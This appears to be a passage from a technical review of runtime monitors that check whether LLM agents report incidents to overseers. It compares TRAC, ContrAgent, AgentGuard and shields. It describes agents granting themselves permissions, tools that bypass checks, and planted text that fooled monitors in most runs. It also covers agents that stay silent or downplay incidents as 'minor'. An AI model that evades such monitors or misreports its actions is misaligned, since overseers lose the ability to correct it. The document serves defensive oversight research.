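Label errors matter more at this scale than monitor speed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a separate system at Anthropic reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, or roughly 220 a month. A labeller that wrongly marks one step in a million as an incident would create 1,000 false obligations in the same month. The next report would clear some of them, but the rest would take the same few reviewers' time away from real cases.

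Labelling can also slow an agent down. Mint gives the delay for Anthropic's check before each action as "usually within seconds", but neither article explains how the check works. A one-second delay is about 190,000 times as long as the 5.2 µs for the simulated evacuation. It matters little for an agent that acts every 80 seconds, but an agent that runs fifty quick searches in a minute would spend most of its time waiting. Only actions that a rule might block need to wait, such as closing a ticket while a report is owed. Labels for other actions can arrive a little later without harm, since nobody expects a report within a second of the incident.

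### Logs and restarts

In Ferrando's tests, writing each event to a log added 76 µs when the program collected records in memory first, and 86 µs when it passed each one to the operating system immediately. The second method protects the log if the monitoring program crashes, but not if the power fails. Protecting against a power failure requires a further command that forces the data onto the disk. The tests didn't include this command, which is usually much slower.

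A monitor for reports needs that command only when its state changes, so three slow writes cover the whole example session.

The log should contain the labels as well as the raw actions, so that the operator can rebuild the monitor's state by replaying the log if the state is lost. At 5.2 µs per event, replaying one day of the platform above, about 32 million steps, takes under three minutes. Without stored labels, the language model would have to label the day's steps again, which would cost about $32,000 under the same assumptions. The operator can also use stored labels to test a new requirement on old sessions, if the requirement uses the same propositions.

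A monitor's verdict can depend on whether the log records an attempt or its completed effect. Ferrando distinguishes the two and counts an approval only when the step that grants it has succeeded. The same rule suits reports. If the agent tries to message the overseer and the messaging service fails, the log should include the attempt, but the monitor must not treat the obligation to report as met. Likewise, an attempted deletion that the platform blocks does not count as data loss.

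### Lost and late events

A lost event affects the reporting duty differently from the rules in the two studies. When Ferrando hid the approval events from a monitor that allows only approved messages, the monitor blocked both legitimate messages in the test, which is a nuisance but one that someone will notice. If the event recording a deletion is lost, the monitor for "report after every incident" stays in its "nothing owed" state, and nobody notices the error.

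AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of step when it detects a gap in the events. The two-state monitor recovers at the next report or unreported incident, since either one determines its state regardless of earlier events. Until then, the cautious choice is to assume that a report is due and ask the agent. A monitor that stores names cannot recover this way, because if it misses a folder's deletion, no later event supplies that folder's name.

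Gaps that leave no trace are worse. Kekatos and colleagues checked every tool in their simulation that could place a medical record somewhere, and found three that bypassed the check on destinations, so the agent could copy a record to a forbidden place without triggering any rule. They now run a test that tries each such tool and passes only if the attempt is refused. An operator who monitors incidents needs a similar test that causes a harmless incident through every tool that can delete or send data and checks whether the monitor moves to "report owed".

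Events can also arrive in the wrong order, and AgenticRV processes them in order of delivery rather than by timestamp. If the record of the deletion at step 3 arrives after the message reporting it at step 6, the monitor processes the report first and then waits for another one. The monitor can also wrongly count an old message that arrives late as meeting a new obligation. Sorting by timestamp fixes both problems if the clocks agree. The monitor then has to hold events long enough for late ones to arrive, but a ten-second wait is harmless when the limit is 30 minutes.

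Deadlines counted in steps are also weak because they depend on what counts as a step. Ferrando points out that filtering out irrelevant events makes an old approval look recent. By the same reasoning, filtering would give an agent more time to report. Kekatos and colleagues found the opposite risk in tool calls that make several facts true at once. If each fact is recorded as a separate entry, the monitor counts more steps than the agent took, and the output does not show the error.

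### Storing open obligations

A monitor that tracks open obligations by name must store a record for each one. If a record with the incident's name, time and session takes 200 bytes, five open incidents for each of the 30,000 agents take 30 MB. A runaway agent with a million unreported deletions would add 200 MB, so any cap on the number of open records should apply to each agent separately.

A monitor also has to match each record to the right incident. Ferrando tested a rule that allows a message about an incident only after an approval for that same incident. When events included incident numbers, the system blocked all six forbidden messages and allowed both permitted ones. Without the numbers, it allowed a message about incident B after an approval for incident A. A monitor without incident numbers would mix up obligations to report in the same way.

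The agent must not be able to edit these records. In the evacuation simulation, the agent had access to the tools for granting permissions, and it gave itself permission to release a medical record and then released it. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who performed each action and ignoring permissions the agent had issued to itself. A report is harder to protect, because the agent is supposed to send it. The best an operator can do is close an obligation only when the messaging service confirms delivery to the overseer and the labeller finds the incident in the delivered text.

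## Controlled experiments on the traces of language-model agents

When the agent is a language model, another language model usually produces the labels that a monitor reads. An operator could also skip the monitor and ask that second model to judge the whole log. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) compared the two approaches on the same logs.

### Labelling each step or judging the whole log

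In their method, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a language model labels each step, and progression rewrites the formula after each step and gives the verdict. The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments. In Trucks, a puzzle from a planning competition, one truck delivers 20 packages under rules such as "package 2 before package 1". In TextWorld, the agent cooks a meal in a text-based kitchen, and in ScienceWorld it takes a measurement with a thermometer. The agents sometimes broke the rules they had been given.

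The auditors had to find every violation. Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with models that judged the log directly. Some judges had only the rules, some also had examples of violations and compliance, and some had the examples plus the correct labels for every step. Each auditor was scored over 40 runs with F1, which combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that the auditor flags. The paper plots the scores without giving the values, but TRAC scored highest in all three environments. It outscored the largest judges even with a small labeller, Qwen 2.5 7B. The correct labels didn't reliably help the judges, so their main difficulty seems to be following a pattern over time rather than recognising single events.

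The labellers were less accurate than this result suggests. In ScienceWorld, 98–99% of their labels were correct. In TextWorld, most models reached the same level, but Qwen got 87%. In Trucks, all six models scored between 77% and 79%. Because the models differ greatly in size, such similar scores suggest a problem with the task rather than the models. The labelling prompt covers one action at a time, but some facts in Trucks, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions. A labeller that must recognise reports faces the same problem with a message like "one folder restored".

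The comparison also favours TRAC because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels from hand-written programs. TRAC with perfect labels would therefore score 100%, while a judge loses points wherever it interprets a rule differently. The version of TRAC tested restarts each formula after a violation. Suppose the rule is "load package 1 at most once" and each loading counts as one event. An agent that loads the package three times breaks the rule at the second loading. TRAC then treats the third loading as the first, so a judge that flags the third loading is marked as giving a false positive. Such cases are probably too rare to explain the whole gap, but having people check some of the verdicts would have given better evidence.

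The reset can also make TRAC miss overdue reports. Suppose incidents occur at steps 3 and 4, each must be reported within two steps, and the agent reports neither. TRAC flags a violation at step 5 and resets. The reset erases the incident at step 4, so TRAC never flags the second missed deadline at step 6.

### Long gaps and many rules

To find out why the judges failed, Alamdari and colleagues gave them artificial traces that removed labels as a possible cause. A typical step reads "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The judges had to decide whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule required one event and then another at some later step. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events, arranged as a tree.

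The gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and eventually did little better than guessing, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models lost accuracy too. The results were similar when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and when each step described more objects.

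A further test used seven kinds of rule. One kind has the same form as "report after every incident" and requires that whenever a triangle appears, a blue item appears at the same step or later. The models read each rule in everyday language, in precise language, and in precise language with the LTL formula. None of these wordings reliably improved accuracy.

The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. A newer model that can run code might write the two-state DFA itself and apply it to the log. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using a monitor than against letting a model write one. Alamdari and colleagues list monitors written by language models as future work.

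### The unpaid invoice

The leading example in the TRAC paper is the requirement that a company eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. This requirement has the same form as "report after every incident", and TRAC can never flag it as violated. For a finished log, TRAC returns the three-valued verdict after each step and has no separate verdict for the end. If an invoice is still unpaid when the log closes, TRAC returns "not violated or satisfied yet", the same verdict it gives when the company has paid every invoice.

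Alamdari and colleagues left TRAC out of the tests on artificial traces because, with correct labels, it makes no mistakes. Any final verdict it gave would be right, but on the triangle rule it would give no final verdict for any trace, whereas the models had to answer "valid" or "invalid". A small change would fix this. When the log closes, the program can evaluate the remaining formula as if the trace had ended, as Winkler and colleagues do.

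The agent experiments did not need this repair because every rule in them either forbids something or has a deadline. The longest deadline is in TextWorld, where an agent that picks up a knife must chop, slice or dice something within four steps. TRAC's results with agents are therefore evidence about safety requirements, including the deadline version of the reporting duty, but not about open-ended requirements.

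ContrAgent gives a verdict when the session ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) introduced it. Two of the three are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent's code started from Sponsio's open-source software. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep, both written in LTLf. Fixed tests supply the labels, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit.

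ContrAgent checks each tool call before it runs and blocks it only if the call would permanently violate a contract. After an incident, "report after every incident" is only currently violated, so the agent can continue other work. When the session ends, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each open obligation, requesting the missing action. If the agent still doesn't take it, the contract fails. In the disk-cleanup example, the agent would get a reminder about the audit logs at step 8. The reminder helps only if the agent can still send messages at that point, and an agent that keeps its session open never gets a reminder.

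An operator can choose a stricter contract that requires the agent to report as its next action. ContrAgent then prompts the agent for the report and rejects every other call until the agent sends it. The agent would have to tell the overseer about the customer records before restoring them. That order is usually good, unless the only backup is about to be lost. Blocking calls cannot force the agent to report, however, so the overseer remains uninformed if the agent gives up after the rejection.

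Xiao and colleagues describe their contracts as compiled into DFAs, but their program, ContrAgent, uses progression and builds only the state it needs. Before deployment, it tests whether any trace satisfies all the contracts together. During a session, it checks each contract separately, so it can miss conflicts between them. For example, "report after every incident" and "no report once the channel has closed" pass the test before deployment because a session without incidents satisfies both. If the agent closes the channel while a report is due, it can no longer keep both contracts, but ContrAgent doesn't detect this until the session ends.

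### Results on rules about the past

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. The only one with live agents was SOPBench, in which agents handle customer requests in seven domains, such as banking and healthcare, and must refuse requests that the company's procedures forbid. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per domain, the averages were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
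|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs across 23 models and only 54.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the misses to rules that their contracts don't cover. Perfect labels for the most important proposition raised the overall catch rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

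On a second benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task in all four without breaking a rule. Nearly all the violations were of a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation ranges from 19% to 59%. Counting violations is therefore informative only if someone also judges which of them matter.

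Two studies replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used the first-order monitor MonPoly to check five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark that builds attacks from tool calls that each look harmless. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

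Much of this imprecision comes from the logs. An AgentDojo user writes one message at the start and can never approve anything after that, so the rules flag every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would produce the same verdicts. The logs also have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a deadline measured in minutes.

ContrAgent did better on AgentDojo. It reduced the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, and in replay it blocked only one of the harmless tasks that the agent had completed. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds. ContrAgent blocks a call if its target, such as a bank account, comes from data the agent has read and doesn't belong to the task. It uses the benchmark's reference solutions to determine what belongs to the task. Deployed agents have no such solutions for new tasks, so the attack success rate would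 probably be higher than 11.1% in real use.

The two studies' results differ more sharply on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety labels. The five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records, which Kekatos and colleagues interpret as a limit on what monitors of tool calls can detect. ContrAgent caught 87.0%, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. The five rules' low detection rate therefore seems to result mostly from the choice of rules. However, Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from R-Judge's list of risks, so a fair test would use records from another source.

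Agent monitors commonly use rules about past events. All five rules in the AgentDojo and STAC study are of this kind, as are the rules in Ferrando's tests and in the evacuation study. FORGE is a system for supervising groups of agents, and according to Xiao and colleagues, its policies can require an earlier event but not a follow-up action. TRAC's agent experiments add rules with short deadlines. Of these six systems, only ContrAgent has a procedure for an open-ended duty that the agent has not met by the end of the session. The procedure includes a reminder, but ContrAgent's main results don't measure how often the reminder works.

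*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study it discusses, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. ContrAgent's 90% on SOPBench looks much better, but the benchmarks differ. The review gives the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, so it's too early to say which result is typical.

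### Predicting violations and intervening

A further version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. Before each step, it samples several possible continuations of the agent's behaviour, each three steps long, and calculates the share that contain a violation. If this share exceeds a threshold, TRAC intervenes. Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

- Resampling generates five candidate actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
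- Prompting adds the remaining formula, in plain English, to the agent's instructions and asks it to double-check.
- Switching takes the next action from a copy of the model that knows only the rules and not the task.

Each method was run 40 times in each of the three environments. For every model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents' task scores did not drop significantly. The best of the three interventions varied, so an operator would have to test all of them on their own agent.

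The predictor would not work for "report after every incident". It counts continuations that reach the verdict "violated", and none do, so the estimated risk is always zero. With a deadline, the predictor works but warns late. If the agent has ten steps to report, a three-step forecast can first include the violation seven steps after the incident. That leaves three steps, which is enough to send a message. TRAC could warn earlier by sampling longer continuations, but these take more compute and depend on more guesses.

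TRAC's samples of the agent's next actions also leave out any new input, such as a database error or a question from the overseer. In the example, the database error at step 4 might prompt the agent to report, but the samples would not contain that error, so the predictor could raise an alarm about an agent that was going to report anyway. Prompting such an agent does little harm, though every forecast requires several extra calls to the model.

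### What a wrong label does to an open obligation

All these verdicts depend on the labels. For the two-state monitor, the four possible errors have different consequences:

| Error | Effect on the monitor | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|
| False report | closes an open obligation | nothing points to it |
| Missed report | leaves a met obligation open | an unnecessary reminder |
| False incident | opens an obligation without cause | a request to report something that never happened |
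| Missed incident | never opens the obligation | nothing points to it |

False reports do the most damage in long sessions, because the labeller gets a new chance to make the mistake at every step. If it wrongly sees a report with probability p at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance that it cancels an open obligation within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives

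1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

So an agent that never reports has a 63% chance of appearing to have done so within 100 steps. Other error rates give the following chances:

| False reports per step | Within 10 steps | Within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of wrongly detecting a report below 5% over 100 steps, the labeller can make that error at most about once in 2,000 steps. The best labellers in TRAC's tests got 98–99% of labels right, but that figure averages over many propositions and covers both false positives and false negatives, so the error rate for a single proposition could be much higher or lower.

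A deadline limits the damage from false reports, because a violation stays on record once the deadline has passed. With a limit of ten steps and a 1% error rate per step, the monitor misses a silent agent only if a false report occurs in the 11 steps from the incident to the deadline, so it raises the alarm in about 90% of such cases (0.99¹¹). Without a deadline, it would still show an open obligation at the end of a 100-step session in only 37% of them.

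In practice, the errors won't be independent. A labeller will hardly ever mistake a list of folders for a report, but if it accepts "cleanup finished, one folder restored" once, it will probably do so again. The risk therefore depends more on the number of messages to the overseer than on the number of steps. Suppose the agent sends five irrelevant messages in 100 steps and the labeller mistakes each for a report with probability 10%. If the errors on those five messages are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A short program can rule out the other 95 steps, but the operator still has to measure the labeller's accuracy on the ambiguous messages.

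Kekatos and colleagues found a similar error in their program, which recognised approvals by searching tool names for short strings. One string, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and the program counted some read-only tools as approvals. Every false approval stopped a rule from firing, just as a false report closes an obligation. After they corrected the labels, the detection rate on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

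Missed reports are much less serious than missed incidents. Suppose the labeller overlooks 5% of each. If it overlooks the message at step 6, the monitor stays in "report owed" and the agent gets a reminder. The agent reports again, and the labeller overlooks both messages in only 0.25% of cases if the errors are independent. If it overlooks the deletion at step 7, it gets no second chance to catch it. The labeller should therefore require less evidence to label an incident than to label a report. An operator could use two labellers, open an obligation when either detects an incident, and close it only when both detect a report. This causes more reminders, and it helps less if both models misread the same sentences.

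### Structured reports and receipts

The most effective remedy for false reports is a dedicated tool for reporting incidents, with fields for the affected folder, what happened and whether the agent could repair it. The monitor then only has to check whether the agent called the tool, which needs no language model. ContrAgent improved only slightly on SOPBench when given perfect labels, which suggests that such simple checks cause few errors. If the agent reports in an ordinary message, the obligation stays open and the agent gets a reminder to use the tool.

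The call shows that the agent sent something, but not that the content is true or complete. An agent could name the right folder and describe the loss of the audit logs as a "minor cleanup issue". A language model still has to compare the text with what happened, but only for calls to this tool, which are few enough that it can reread the whole session each time.

Incidents are harder to structure because an agent that fails to report an incident may also fail to declare it, so the operator has to recognise incidents from the agent's actions. In the STAC study, 136 of the 483 attacks (28%) ended in an action outside all five risky classes, such as a change to a spam filter. An operator who relied on those classes would have missed them. A broader definition, such as any deletion outside a folder for temporary files, catches more incidents but also triggers unnecessary reminders.

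The log also needs the right fields. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve for each event, including a timestamp, the object of the action, the recipient and the state before and after. They don't include an incident number, which a monitor needs to distinguish two deletions of the same folder.

An operator can go further and close an obligation only when the overseer confirms receiving the report. This receipt is better evidence than a call by the agent because it comes from a person who has presumably read the message. However, an attacker might fake one by hiding the words "report received" on a web page that the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested a comparable trick on rules that trust bank accounts and email addresses if they appeared earlier in the log. One planted line fooled the monitor in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. When the monitor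 accepted only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made, the trick never worked, and the monitor detected the original attacks as well as before. A monitor should likewise accept a receipt only if it answers a report that the agent actually sent. This doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the messaging service.

Receipts also make the verdict depend on the overseer, who may be asleep. In ContrAgent, it's therefore safer to write two separate contracts, one for the agent's duty to report and one for the overseer's duty to confirm, so that a missing receipt counts only against the overseer. A single contract could have "the overseer eventually confirms every report" as its assumption and "report after every incident" as its guarantee, but if the assumption were false when the session ended, ContrAgent would not hold the agent to its guarantee at all. One unconfirmed report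 about the customer records would then excuse the agent's silence about the audit logs.

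## Tests of monitors that predict or prevent a missed report

ContrAgent can remind an agent of an open obligation or reject its other calls, but if the agent still doesn't report, the overseer receives nothing. A stronger monitor could change what the agent does so that the requirement holds, or estimate early whether a report is likely.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider described security automata, which watch a program and halt it as soon as it violates a requirement. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier write in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2010) that such monitors can enforce only safety requirements. A program that has not yet met a liveness requirement could still meet it later, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it should halt the program.

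Halting the agent does harm when the requirement is to report something. If the monitor stops the agent at step 3 of the disk-cleanup session, the agent can't report the loss of the customer records. The deadline version of the requirement is a safety requirement, so a halting monitor can enforce it, but this doesn't help the overseer. With k = 2, the monitor can halt the agent after step 4. The shortened trace doesn't violate the requirement because it ends before the deadline, but the agent never reports the loss.

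Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker introduced edit automata, monitors that can also hold an action back and release it later, which is enough to enforce some liveness requirements. Falcone and colleagues worked out which requirements a monitor with finite but unbounded memory can enforce this way. Their condition is that every infinite trace that violates the requirement has a longest prefix that satisfies it. The monitor lets that prefix through and holds back the rest.

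"Report after every incident" meets this condition. Every trace that violates the requirement contains an incident that no report ever follows, and every prefix from that step on has an open obligation. So a monitor can enforce the requirement even though it can never give a final verdict on it. The monitor can hold the agent's actions until a report comes, so it doesn't have to predict whether one will.

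The requirement "from some point on, the agent causes no more incidents" fails the condition. If incidents and quiet steps alternate forever, each quiet step ends a longer prefix that looks acceptable, so there is no longest such prefix. To enforce the requirement, a monitor would have to recognise the last incident when it happened.

Falcone and colleagues' monitor chooses its operation from the four-valued verdict. It releases everything while the requirement is currently satisfied and stores new steps while it is currently violated. At a permanent violation it halts the program, and at permanent satisfaction it switches itself off. The disk-cleanup session would go like this:

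| Step | Verdict on "report after every incident" | Operation | Steps released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | currently satisfied | release | 1 and 2 |
| 3–5 | currently violated | store | none |
| 6 | currently satisfied | release | 3 to 6 |
| 7–8 | currently violated | store | none |

The audit logs survive, because the agent never sends the report that would release the second deletion.

This theory treats the agent's steps as a fixed sequence, but the database error at step 4 occurs only because the deletion has taken effect. If the monitor holds the deletion, there is no error and nothing to restore, and an agent waiting for the tool's response may not continue. A practical version would hold back only the deletion and let messages through. The agent would then have to announce an incident before it happens instead of reporting it afterwards. That is better for the overseer, but it works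 only if the labeller recognises the incident in advance, and the command at step 3 may not show that the folder holds live customer records. Falcone and colleagues prove their results but report no experiments.

### When the monitor sends the report itself

Falcone and colleagues mention in a footnote that a monitor could instead correct a trace by adding events. Here the obvious event to add is the missing report. Without a deadline, the monitor can always wait one more step for the agent, so it needs a rule for when to send the report itself. It could write to the overseer as soon as any incident occurs, or only if the agent hasn't done so within, say, ten minutes.

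Either way, the formula is true. A message such as "the agent deleted folder X at 14:04" also gives the overseer enough information to stop a nightly job from overwriting the backup. The monitor cannot explain why the agent deleted the folder, though it can attach the log.

But the monitor can report only the incidents that the labeller recognises, and for those the operator hardly needs the agent's cooperation. An agent's own reports are worth most when the labeller has missed something. A monitor that fills in for a silent agent does nothing for such cases, and it can hide the fact that the agent doesn't report. The log should therefore use separate propositions for reports by the agent and reports by the monitor. The overseer's need for information gives the requirement

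G(incident → F(agent_report ∨ monitor_report)),

while G(incident → F agent_report) still measures the agent. If the second formula fails often while the first always holds, the operator has a working alarm and an agent that doesn't report what it does.

### The chance of a report within k steps

The operator may prefer to step in before a deadline passes, which requires a forecast. TRAC's three-step samples always put the risk for an open-ended duty at zero, but a probabilistic model of the agent can look arbitrarily far ahead. Consider a model with three states: "report owed", "reported" and "closed without a report". In past sessions, an agent that owed a report sent it at the next step in 20% of cases, closed the session in 10% and carried on with other work in 70%. If pₖ is the chance of a report within k steps, then p₀ = 0 and

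pₖ = 0.2 + 0.7 pₖ₋₁, which gives pₖ = (2/3)(1 − 0.7ᵏ).

| Steps allowed | Chance of a report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 65% |
| no limit | 67% |

So one obligation in three ends in silence, however long the deadline.

Koohestani (2025) proposes AgentGuard, a monitor that builds such models while the agent runs. AgentGuard records each tool call as a move between states and updates the probabilities from the observed frequencies. It then passes the model to Storm, a program that computes the probability that a temporal formula holds. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs with 14 tools. One query computes the probability that the agent never writes a fix, and replacing "write_fix" with "report" gives the probability that it never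 reports.

AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent chooses an action and the probability of each possible next state depends on that action. The query returns the maximum probability over all the ways the agent could choose. If "carry on with other work" is always available, an agent could choose it every time, so the maximum probability of permanent silence is 100% for good and bad agents alike. To get a forecast, the operator has to fix the choices at their observed frequencies, as in the three-state example.

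AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no measured results, including how often predicted failures occur or how early the warnings come. The paper's figures for how often RepairAgent picks one search tool over another, 75% and 25%, are illustrations. Developers must define the states by hand, and Koohestani expects repeated checks of the whole model to become slow for complex agents.

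The choice of states strongly affects the forecast. In the three-state model, the chance of an eventual report is still 67% after twenty silent steps, because the state doesn't record how long the report has been due. A real agent that hasn't reported a deletion after twenty steps probably never will. Separate states for short and long waits would fix this, but there would be fewer observations for each state.

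Rare failures are even harder to estimate from observed frequencies. If an agent has reported all of its first 50 incidents, its estimated chance of staying silent is zero. But an agent that stays silent after 5% of incidents has about an 8% chance of producing the same record (0.95⁵⁰), so an estimate of zero does not mean the agent will always report.

### Checking that the model still fits the agent

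An agent's behaviour can change after a software update or when users bring it new tasks, and the monitor's model of the agent may then be wrong. If the model consists of fixed rules, a single step that is impossible under those rules can reveal the error, and assumption-based monitors then give the verdict "out of model". No single step is impossible under a model that gives every outcome some probability, so the check has to be statistical.

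Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use "alignment" for the fit between a model and the system it describes. Before each step, their monitor takes the model's probabilities for the next state. After the step, it scores them, for instance with the Brier score. This adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, where the observed state counts as 1 and every other state as 0. If the three-state model predicts 70%, 20% and 10% and the agent reports, the score is

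0.7² + (1 − 0.2)² + 0.1² = 1.14.

Lower scores are better. The monitor averages the scores and puts an interval around the average. The operator sets in advance the probability that the interval contains the true expected average at every step of the run. This guarantee holds even if the system changes during the run, but it covers only the steps already taken.

A single score is hard to interpret because even a perfect model of a random system scores above zero, so Henzinger and colleagues built a second monitor that compares two models on the same observations. They tested it on eight standard Markov chains, which are probabilistic models without choices, and altered a copy of each in two ways. When they inverted the transition probabilities, the monitor rated the reference model higher in every comparison, after 29 to 78 observations on average. When they added random noise, it reached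 a decision in 28 of 32 comparisons, after 63 to 562 observations, and was still undecided in the other four after 1,000. On an Apple M2 Pro, one update took about 0.2 milliseconds with ten possible states and 0.26 with a million.

These results are encouraging, but the tests used simulated chains, not language-model agents. The errors that matter for reports can also be much harder to detect. Suppose the agent in the three-state example starts reporting with probability 10% and closing with probability 20%, the reverse of what the model expects. The chance of an eventual report falls from two in three to one in three, but the expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With an error probability of 5%, the formula in Henzinger and colleagues' paper implies that the monitor would need about 4,100 steps with an open obligation, or roughly 1,200 incidents, before it ranked a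 correct model above the outdated one. A person counting how many obligations ended in a report would notice the change after a few dozen.

Henzinger and colleagues' third monitor gives more weight to the outcomes that matter. If it gives no weight to steps on which the agent keeps working, the gap in this example grows from 0.02 to about 0.07 per step. In their two small demonstrations, the weighted monitor's interval narrowed more slowly than the ordinary monitor's, but in one it still detected a dangerous mismatch earlier.

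All three monitors rely on observing the true state. If a labeller regularly accepts "cleanup finished, one folder restored" as a report, the model learns from those labels and the monitor checks the model against more of them, so it finds a good fit despite the labelling error.

### Shields that steer towards a goal

A shield is a program that overrides an agent's choices at runtime so that the agent meets a requirement. Most shields enforce safety. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built one that also enforces liveness for policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Such a policy assigns a probability to every available action, and STARs adjusts these probabilities before the agent acts, without changing the policy itself.

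For each goal, the shield counts how often the agent has had the chance to make progress and has not taken it. Applied to reports, if the policy would report with probability p and has let c steps pass since the incident, the shield gives the action "report" the weight p + γc, where γ sets the strength of enforcement. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ. With p = 10%, one other action and θ = 5%, the chance of a report at the next step develops as follows:

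| Silent steps so far | No shield | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| 17 | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| 170 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The agent stays silent for ten steps in 35% of cases without the shield, and in about 1% with γ = 0.1. The shield in effect sets a deadline, here 17 or 170 silent steps, but the pressure to report builds gradually. An operator can change γ during a session, so a serious incident could get a higher value than a misplaced file.

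Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent meets its goal if the goal was achievable from where it started. They also observe that an agent without a shield will almost surely reach every goal again and again if its policy gives every action some probability and it can always get from any state to any other. In practice, the visits are extremely rare. An agent with a 0.01% chance of reporting at each step likewise satisfies "eventually report" with probability 1 if the session never ends, but it takes 10,000 steps on average.

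The main experiment used 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. A simulated robot had learned to collect rewards in one region, and the shield had to make it return regularly to another. Over 100,000 steps per grid, STARs brought the robot back much more often than a simple method that made its movements more random, at a similar average reward. A higher γ produced more visits and less reward, and the loss of reward was greater when the two regions were far apart. Anand and colleagues plot these results but don't give exact figures. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely anywhere, and the shield directed it to the landing pad. They show recordings of this test but don't report a success rate.

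The shield needs a graph of the states and the moves between them, but not the probabilities of those moves. No one could draw such a graph for most tasks of a language-model agent, but a graph for reports might need only a handful of states, such as "report owed" and "channel closed". Carrying out the action the shield selects is harder. A grid robot moves left when the shield selects "left", but if the shield selects "report", something still has to write the message. The operator can force a call to the reporting tool, but the language model may then write only "routine cleanup completed".

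### When the environment breaks the shield's assumptions

A shield built on a false assumption can fail when the agent needs it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repairs the assumptions during the run. GR(1) is a part of LTL in which each specification requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. When an observation contradicts an assumption, the program weakens the assumption to fit the observation and checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are not, it weakens those too, and then builds a new shield.

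One test was a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the original specification assumed that both never happen at once. In the changed mine they did. The program repaired the rule so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. These are averages from the changed mine, where a higher reward is better:

| Controller | Reward | Tests that met the repaired rules |
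|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned policy, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The adaptive shield replaced the policy's action in 19% of steps. Two methods that build the rules into training instead of using a shield met the repaired rules in only 1% of tests.

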